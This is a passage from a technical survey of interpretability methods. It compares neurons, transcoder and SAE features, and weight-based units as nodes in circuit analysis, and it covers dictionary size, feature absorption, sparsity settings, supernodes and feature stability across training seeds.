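Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to decide how to count a neuron. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product $\sigma(g) \times u$, where $g$ and $u$ are computed with separate weights. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged, so if $g$ is 3, the activation is about 6 when $u$ is 2 and about −6 when $u$ is −2. These two cases are caused by different inputs and push the block's output in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, each with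 its own encoder and decoder vector.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, these features form a distinct cluster, so the category isn't just a product of the chosen cutoff.

In the late layers of Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37.1 per cent in the largest. But they made up 57.9 to 82.8 per cent of the features active on a typical token, because they activated more than ten times as often as other features. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one, which had about 38 per cent. In early layers their share was at most a third, and it fell with stricter pruning.

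The features that copy neurons also seem to account for most of what a transcoder does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how each MLP block and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for a whole transcoder, the same for its neuron-copying features alone, and 0.05 for all its other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. The transcoder features that copy these neurons were the only ones with strong effects on the answer, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. The similarity test doesn't prove that the other features are useless, because it covers only tiny changes and even 0.3 is a low similarity.

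The number of neuron copies in a transcoder also depends on where its features start in training. When they started from random directions, as is usual, 11 per cent of the encoder vectors in one layer of Gemma 3 4B ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature at a neuron's direction instead, 92 per cent did, and training reached the same loss sooner. A researcher could therefore train two dictionaries that reconstruct the MLP block equally well, one made mostly of neurons and the other mostly of other directions. They couldn't tell from the training loss which describes the block better.

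Based on their results, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a fair neuron baseline that keeps roughly the 64 strongest neurons in a layer for each token and counts positive and negative activations separately. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw the same with untreated neurons. Neurons predicted the model's output better than transcoders did after they trained a linear map to correct for the discarded neurons, so the fair baseline does require some training.

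The second rule is to avoid transcoders with fewer than about four features per neuron. In a narrow dictionary, a large share of the features duplicate neurons the model already has. In one Gemma 3 4B layer, about 8,100 of 32,000 features were neuron features, compared with 11,500 of a million in the largest dictionary. Mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP block into many smaller ones and use only a few at a time, have so many neurons that the rule practically excludes transcoders.

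The rule concerns transcoders, but it suggests that SAEs with a larger dictionary might have beaten the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B instead of tying with them. The SAEs in that comparison had only about 2.3 features for each MLP neuron.

### Equal size without equal readability

If two circuits each have 200 nodes but people can understand the nodes of only one, that one is more useful. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate the interpretability of units from 0 to 100.

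| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for subject-verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The gap is large, but the "neurons" rated here include coordinates of the residual stream, so the ratings probably underestimate how readable MLP neurons are.

In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues used the biographies to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. Its accuracy on balanced data was 61.9 per cent, which rose to 88.5 per cent after a person read through the important features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Neurons, again in the broad sense, were too hard to interpret for a person to do the same. The researchers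 instead gave the neuron method extra data that showed which neurons affected predictions of gender, but accuracy reached only 75.5 per cent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the narrower definition, and their results are much more mixed:

| Test | Better unit |
|---|---|
| Matching the model's predictions | neurons, after the linear correction |
| Reconstructing the MLP output | transcoder features |
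| Reading a property of the text from a few units | neurons, or a tie, for all eight transcoders tested |
| Representing a particular two-word phrase | transcoder features |
| Having a coherent meaning at the strongest activations | about equal |
| Having a coherent meaning at all activation levels | transcoder features |

The results for two-word phrases show why reading a property from a few units can be misleading, because the neurons carried information about a phrase without representing it. Neurons distinguished texts with a given phrase from texts without it almost perfectly. But the passage that most activated the selected neuron almost never contained the phrase, while the passage that most activated the selected transcoder feature contained it in 75.6 per cent of cases.

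The last two rows matter for anyone labelling a circuit. Analysts usually label a unit from the passages that activate it most, and on those passages neurons are about as clear as transcoder features. But a neuron may be only moderately active on the prompt being studied, and its moderate activations can have a different meaning. In the Dallas circuit, for example, the description of one neuron in the "say Austin" group refers to words ending in "un".

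Learned features can separate unrelated meanings that a single neuron responds to. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder's features combine two to four neurons and respond only to "red". This is only one example, but it is what we would expect under the superposition hypothesis.

Even if a feature is readable, the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAE directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Ratings and automatic labels are therefore not enough to establish which unit is better without interventions on the model.

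The answer probably also varies by model and layer. The case for neurons is strongest in late layers, where many transcoder features copy them, and weakest in early layers. Neurons may also be better units in newer architectures. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-number design in Llama's MLP blocks, which Pythia lacks, lets a model store more features without making its neurons less selective. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, neurons represented the test phrases in 20.1 per cent of cases, far more often than in ordinary models.

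For circuits in late MLP layers, an analyst now needs a reason to prefer a dictionary over neurons. Studying a rare or narrow concept is a good reason, but getting a smaller circuit is no longer enough by itself. Neither unit is adequate for every question. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from one example to the next, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

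### Units taken from the weights

Neurons and learned features both describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights that perform it. A weight matrix has no obvious parts, though. The simplest 2 × 2 matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, is the sum of one piece for each axis and also the sum of one piece for each diagonal:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

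In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use training to choose among such divisions. They write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs for each token, and training favours solutions that need few. Training also requires the model's output to stay about the same even when an adversary weakens or switches off any combination of the others.

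In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 subcomponents, of which the model needed about 205 for a typical token. Many of the subcomponents didn't fit inside the usual units. Removing one subcomponent in layer 1 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. An analyst who used heads as nodes would have split this mechanism into several parts.

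The analyst still has choices to make. For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind the prediction of "her". They found six when they switched off everything else, and 150 when the circuit also had to keep working while the adversary controlled the rest. The six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary controlled the rest. The circuit of six would therefore have passed an ordinary sufficiency test even though it leaves out most of the relevant computation. Different training runs produced only loosely similar subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. They also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, so the analyst has to choose the penalty that favours simple ones.

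Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The nodes in their circuits are neurons and single coordinates of the attention heads and the residual stream. An edge is any nonzero weight between two nodes, so finding edges requires no scoring method. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall performance.

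One of these circuits closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A second circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a better test than most circuits have been given, because the researchers predicted a failure on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

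Both approaches mostly move the choice of unit into training rather than remove it. Gao and colleagues had to decide how many weights could be nonzero and how accurate each pruned circuit must be, and they removed some leftover nodes by hand. Some of the remaining nodes have several meanings. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

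To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations. In an early test, they changed the coordinate that records the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the existing model. This made the existing model much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Used this way, the sparse model is a stand-in, like a transcoder, and it too could produce the right output through a different computation from the existing model's.

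## Dictionary size and sparsity

Before training, an analyst who uses learned features as units has to choose how many features the dictionary will contain and how many should be active at once. Li and Subramani used dictionaries with about 16,000 features per layer, while the one that Lindsey and colleagues used for the Dallas prompt had 30 million in total. A larger dictionary adds features and also changes those found in a smaller one, so its size affects more than the level of detail.

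### New, split and absorbed features

Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary represent things the smaller one missed. Others come from feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several narrower ones. A feature for mathematics might split into one for algebra and one for geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a mild case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". This does little harm, since both features are easy to recognise and an analyst can treat them as one.

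Absorption is worse, because a general feature keeps its apparent meaning but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model stores "starts with S" and "snake" as two directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1 on the word "snake". Once the dictionary has a feature for "snake", it can represent the word in two ways:

| On the word "snake" | Separate features | Absorption |
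|---|---|---|
| Activation of the "starts with S" feature | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the "snake" feature | 1 | 1 |
| What the "snake" feature writes | snake | snake + starts with S |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct the word perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 2λ with separate features and λ with absorption. The "starts with S" feature still activates on "sand" and "short", so an analyst who looks at the examples that activate it most strongly would see nothing wrong.

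Chanin and colleagues prove that training favours absorption whenever one concept always comes with another. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). In the snake example, the average total activation of the two features is

$$p_{\text{snake}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other S-words}}$$

If "snake" makes up 1 per cent of tokens and other S-words make up 9 per cent, the average total activation per token falls from 0.11 to 0.10 as $\delta$, the share of the "starts with S" direction absorbed into the "snake" feature, rises from 0 to 1. Many training methods hold every decoder vector at length 1. The "snake" feature then needs an activation of about 1.41 to write both directions, which is still less than the total of 2 that two separate features would need.

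The feature for a general concept can weaken when a narrower concept is present, even if the two don't always occur together. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues let a narrow concept appear without its general one in 5 per cent of cases. The general feature's activation still fell from 1.00 when the general concept appeared alone to 0.67 when the narrow concept was also present.

Gemma 2 2B provides a real example. One feature responded to most words starting with "s" but not to "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it wrote a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. Removing everything in the feature except its "starts with S" component had no significant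 effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed component.

Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred dictionaries tested and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and one narrow feature accounts for most of the effect. First letters were chosen because anyone can check the right answer, but they are an unusual concept, so the rate for concepts such as "Texas" could be quite different. Researchers still use the same first-letter tests on newer designs, including *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges features in a hierarchy.

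In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for missed cases without first choosing a concept. They gave a language model passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the average share fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 features to a million, and they saw the same decline across seven SAE designs. Human raters generally agreed that the passages a feature missed were similar to those that activated it.

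Even features with a clear meaning could be unreliable. Of 1,347 such features in a dictionary of one million features, 82 failed to activate on at least half of the new passages. The comparison between sizes is somewhat uncertain, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were too rare or stopped activating when the passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 51 per cent of features at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger.

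### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025), such a list of features would have to be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). The paper introduces one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

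"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether dictionaries are complete using eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 features. It adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method it calls stitching. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice.

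Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compared features' decoder vectors. They counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new features to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The difference in size accounts for most of these mismatches, since 94 per cent of features had a match when the two dictionaries were the same size.

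The remaining features overlapped with ones in the smaller dictionary, so the researchers swapped them in as replacements. They added the new features first and then made the swaps, converting the dictionary of 768 features step by step into one of 12,288. The method also worked on two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 features, with a lower cutoff of 0.4. They set both cutoffs after exploring the data, so the exact share of new features is less informative than the drop in error.

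Some features in the larger dictionaries seemed to be combinations of features in the smaller ones, because each resembled several of them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that stores three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a feature for every pair and activate only "blue square". The larger dictionary adds no information, but the sparsity penalty favours it because fewer features are active, just as it favours absorption.

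To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first, a design they call a meta-SAE. An ordinary SAE breaks an activation into features, and a meta-SAE breaks a feature into "meta-features". They applied one with 2,304 meta-features to the dictionary of 49,152, using about four for each feature on average. Here are two of the results:

| Feature | Meta-features |
|---|---|
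| Albert Einstein | scientists; famous people; astronomy; German; electricity; words starting with a capital E |
| Android (the operating system) | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time when given descriptions of the meta-features, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so large-dictionary features seem to be partly combinations of small-dictionary ones.

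The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the decomposition is far from complete. A sensible breakdown of "Einstein" also doesn't prove that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. A later layer might use the whole direction to retrieve a fact that applies to no other German scientist. A different choice of meta-SAE size might also give different parts.

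These results are strong evidence that making SAEs larger won't lead to one complete list of atomic features, because the small dictionaries missed some features and the large ones contained combinations of features. The results don't rule out that another method could find such a list, and they don't identify the best dictionary size for a given task. Leask and colleagues also studied only two fairly small models and none of the largest dictionaries.

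Many features persist when the dictionary size changes, however. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) searched a larger dictionary for each feature in a smaller one. In early layers, over 80 per cent had a nearly identical counterpart, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In another comparison, only 55 to 65 per cent did, although the average cosine similarity of the best matches was still about 0.90.

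Whether the number of features keeps growing with dictionary size may depend on the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested a toy network whose tasks limit how many meaningful features it can have. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off with a moderate penalty but kept rising at every size tested with a weak one. The paper attributes this rise to splitting. Chanin and colleagues found the opposite relationship in Gemma 2 2B, where splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries. They measured splitting differently, by checking whether a second feature helped to recognise a letter, so the two results may not conflict. But neither a weak nor a strong penalty looks like a reliable way to avoid splitting.

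### How many features should be active

L0 is the average number of active features per token. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a tradeoff between readability and accurate reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 also has a correct value, and that a dictionary trained with the wrong one learns the wrong features.

Suppose concept B is present in 80 per cent of the cases where A is, each with strength 1, and the dictionary can activate only one feature. The average squared error is 0.8 if that feature writes A alone, and 0.16 if it writes A plus 0.8 of B. Training therefore produces the mixed feature, even though A and B are separate concepts in the model.

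Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in a toy model that an SAE can mix concepts together when L0 is too low. The model had five concepts, of which two were present on average, and one concept tended to appear alongside each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. With L0 set to 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even though it started there, and the features for the other four concepts each included some of the first concept's direction. When the first concept tended to be absent alongside the others, those four features included a negative amount of its direction. They suggest that a language model SAE's feature for French poetry might similarly contain a negative amount of Harry Potter.

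In a larger toy model, 11 of 50 concepts were present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true concepts had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their error at a given L0, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

Setting L0 too high also mixed concepts but left many features correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of learned features, reports similar results on synthetic data. The SAE recovered the true features poorly when too few features were active, and when too many were active it could recover all the true features but might add near-duplicates.

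Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between decoder vectors, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their toy models. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of features also predicted properties of the text best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their features may be mixtures.

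The method is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, because the overlap in Gemma 2 2B was almost flat over a wide range. A single L0 may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, some features in that model seemed active too often and others not often enough. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found the clearest first-letter features in the same model at an L0 of 25 to 50 in early layers and 50 to 100 in later ones. They used different SAEs, but the gap suggests that the best L0 depends on the concept the analyst is studying.

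Raising L0 would also make circuits much harder to read. Going from 50 to 200 active features per token multiplies the nodes in an unpruned graph by 4 and the possible edges by about 16.

### Five criteria for interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed a framework for judging whether a dictionary can serve as a set of "atomic interpretable units". It has five criteria:

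- no two features represent the same concept;
- every concept has a feature;
- each feature represents only one concept;
- no feature goes unused;
- only a few features are active on any one input.

Under the framework, the right dictionary size is the number of concepts in the model. A dictionary with fewer features must leave some concepts out or put several into one feature, and one with more will have unused or duplicate features. But the framework provides no way to calculate the right size, because the number of concepts depends on the level of detail an analyst wants, and nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model.

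Zhang and Wang also tested more than 600 SAEs, focusing on dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to rank three passages by how strongly they would activate it. The second model got the full ranking right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the rest, compared with 17 per cent by chance. The gap between the two groups is small, and it didn't appear in two of the seven SAE designs. This difference matters for circuits because analysts are most likely to encounter dominant features.

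Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates, which write in almost the same direction. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature activated on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but adding either one to the model raised the score of the same next word, "aim", on most of the prompts tested. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. An analyst who built one circuit from a prompt with "the" and another from a prompt with "whose" could find different nodes with much the same effect.

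### What happens to circuits

Very few studies build the same circuit with dictionaries of several sizes and compare the results, so most claims about how dictionary size affects circuits are inferred from these findings about features.

Two measurements come close to showing whether a circuit diagram would lead to the same conclusion with a dictionary of another size, but neither does. Li and Subramani's reuse scores barely changed when the dictionaries were four times as large. Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLP blocks with CLTs of different sizes and found that, with larger CLTs, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original more often. A larger dictionary can therefore leave less of the computation unexplained.

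The known properties of features suggest that the Dallas graph could change in several ways. Every mention of Dallas is also a mention of a place in Texas, just as every use of the word "snake" is also a use of a word that starts with S.

| What the dictionary does with "Texas" | Path in the graph | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Has no feature for it | error node → say Austin | the graph is incomplete |
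| Has one feature | Dallas → Texas → say Austin | two steps |
| Splits it into "Texas cities" and "Texas politics" | Dallas → both → say Austin | two steps |
| Absorbs it into "Dallas" | Dallas → say Austin | the model memorised the answer |

Feature splitting adds nodes to the circuit but doesn't change the conclusion, unless the narrower features are each weak enough to fall below the pruning threshold. Feature absorption changes the conclusion even though the model's computation is the same. After absorption, the "Dallas" feature also writes the Texas direction, but an analyst would label it "Dallas" because it activates only on that word.

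The experiment on "short" suggests a way to check whether the model uses Texas even though the graph has no node for it. The analyst could remove only the Texas direction from the "Dallas" feature's output and see whether the model still answers "Austin". If the answer changes, the model was using Texas. Without such a test, a graph that lacks a general concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

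Absorption evidently didn't hide the intermediate step in the published studies of this prompt, which all found units for "Texas".

### Nested dictionaries and task-specific sizes

A Matryoshka SAE is meant to keep general features intact as the dictionary grows. It consists of several dictionaries trained at once, each containing all the smaller ones. For example, the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000, and all 16,000 might each have to reconstruct the activation on their own.

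In the earlier example, suppose the inner dictionary includes "starts with S" but not "snake". If "starts with S" is active on the word "snake", the inner dictionary misses only the snake direction and has a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption adds 1 to the error and reduces the penalty by λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss when λ is below 1.

The disadvantage is that inner dictionaries are small, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that small dictionaries mix correlated concepts, much as overly sparse ones do. With the earlier word frequencies and equal weight on both levels, the total error is lowest when the "starts with S" feature also adds about 5 per cent of the snake direction on every S-word. The analyst also has to choose the size of each level. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the most dominant features of Matryoshka SAEs still scored 4 points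 below the rest.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single features to recognise properties of a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive, the best size varied by dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without affecting others, larger dictionaries tended to do worse, though not consistently.

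This approach requires several dictionaries and a way to score them on the task. Circuit research often lacks such a score, because the right explanation is what the analyst is trying to find. An analyst who tries five sizes and reports the most readable graph may be choosing the explanation they expected. Choosing the size first, using other prompts, or reporting all five graphs would be safer.

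### Supernodes

Analysts can also repair splitting after training by merging related features into a supernode. The boxes labelled "Texas" and "say Austin" in the Dallas diagram are supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt in which the model completes an acronym for a group with "Digital" in its name. Three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three had positive edges to the same later features.

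A supernode is therefore another choice of unit, and it depends on the prompt. If answering a question depended on whether "digital" described a camera or a company, the same three features might belong in separate groups. A supernode can also hide features with mixed meanings. One feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced the judgement with fixed rules. They recorded which words activated each feature most on a few extra prompts about the relevant concepts. The rules grouped features with the same role and name into one supernode. They applied the rules to a Dallas graph from Gemma 2 2B with 1,182 features and compared the result with a public diagram that a person had made for the same prompt.

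| | Rules | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 458 | 21 |
| Supernodes | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness score | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement score | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps to "Austin" | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

The last row reports interventions on prompts about 49 other states, which suppressed the features for each state and its city and capital, and boosted the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The two groupings worked about equally well, whereas random features never worked and the most influential individual features worked for at most 6 states. The interventions thus support the general account of the prompt but can't show whether "Texas" should be a group of a few features or of many.

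The test is also more lenient than it looks. The two groupings differed only in which features were boosted, since the rules chose the suppressed features in both cases. The researchers also tried several combinations and strengths for each swap and counted the swap as a success if any of them worked. With the rules alone, swaps succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time between all pairs of states, but only 18.9 per cent between painters.

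Merging features also can't repair absorption. A "Dallas" feature that writes the Texas direction belongs in both the "Dallas" and "Texas" supernodes, but Birardi and Paulo's rules put each feature in only one.

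## Retraining the dictionary from another random seed

Two researchers can train dictionaries of the same type, size and sparsity on the same text and still get different features, because training starts from random vectors that depend on the seed. Attention heads and neurons are already part of the model, so this problem affects only circuits made of learned features.

### Matching the features of two runs

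A dictionary's features have no natural order. Feature 12 in one run might correspond to feature 9,000 in another, so researchers have to pair up the features before comparing the runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the cosine similarity between the features of two runs and used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

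By this rule, two SAEs with about 32,000 features for an MLP block of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, even though they were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one run. With nine runs on the Pythia block, about 35 per cent of a run's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

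Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst who trained only the second dictionary would probably have had no single unit for those country names.

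Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic in *Position*. They argue that suitable training can make features highly consistent, and they report a consistency of 0.80 for an SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M. This number is not a share of features. It is the average similarity after matching:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\big(d_i,\; d'_{m(i)}\big)\right|$$

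Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ in one run, and $d'_{m(i)}$ is the decoder vector of its partner in the other run. Suppose five pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55. Their average is 0.80, but only 60 per cent of them pass a cutoff of 0.7. The two studies' results are therefore closer than the figures of 0.80 and 42 per cent suggest.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) applied a loose and a strict rule to the same dictionaries. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on small amounts of text and matched each one to an SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

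| Tokens in the smaller run | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Same partner, and both similarities at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 5 million tokens, two thirds of features have a match in the retrained dictionary under a loose matching rule, but almost none do under a strict one. The strict rule seems closer to what an analyst needs, because matched features that are only moderately similar can represent quite different things. One such pair matched a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

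These dictionaries were trained on different data but may have shared a seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random vectors. Starting from the same vectors makes matching features easier to find. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries, after learning from its developers that every SAE in it started from one seed.

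The remaining gap between the two seed studies probably has several causes. Song and colleagues picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and their dictionary was half the size. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that dictionaries of only 15 features matched 93.3 per cent of the time across five seeds.

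### Which features come back

The two studies also differ on which type of dictionary is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the usual penalty on total activation were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a much larger test, with 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of them. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent, then compared dictionary types:

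| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose, although the more stable ReLU dictionary also explained less of the activation. *Position* may have found the opposite because its penalised SAEs had many features that hardly ever activate, and rare features agree poorly between runs. Even in the TopK dictionary, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. An average over the whole dictionary gives equal weight to a feature that almost never activates and one that appears in every circuit.

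Longer training reduces the problem but doesn't seem to remove it. In the GPT-2 test, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

For circuits, it matters more whether the unstable features have much effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because they activate less often. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable features were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. The damage was averaged over ordinary text, though, so a circuit for a spelling task could still depend heavily on features that another run would lack.

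A feature that does not reappear may also have been replaced by an equally good alternative. For example, three-dimensional space has its standard axes, but axes along (2, 2, −1), (2, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 2) are also at right angles to one another, so either set can describe every point. The highest cosine similarity between an axis from one set and an axis from the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so a matching rule with a cutoff of 0.7 would find no matches between the two sets.

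Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run occupied a lower-dimensional region of the activation space than the stable features did, and the unstable features from other runs occupied much the same region. In a toy model with 20 concepts represented in a plane, SAEs found the plane but divided it differently in each run, and a given feature reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. They acknowledge that these results don't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

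Researchers can combine dictionaries from several runs instead of relying on one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many dictionaries, removed duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was much more stable, but the method requires training all the other dictionaries first.

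### Transcoders from two seeds

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the seed test with TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, requiring similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors.

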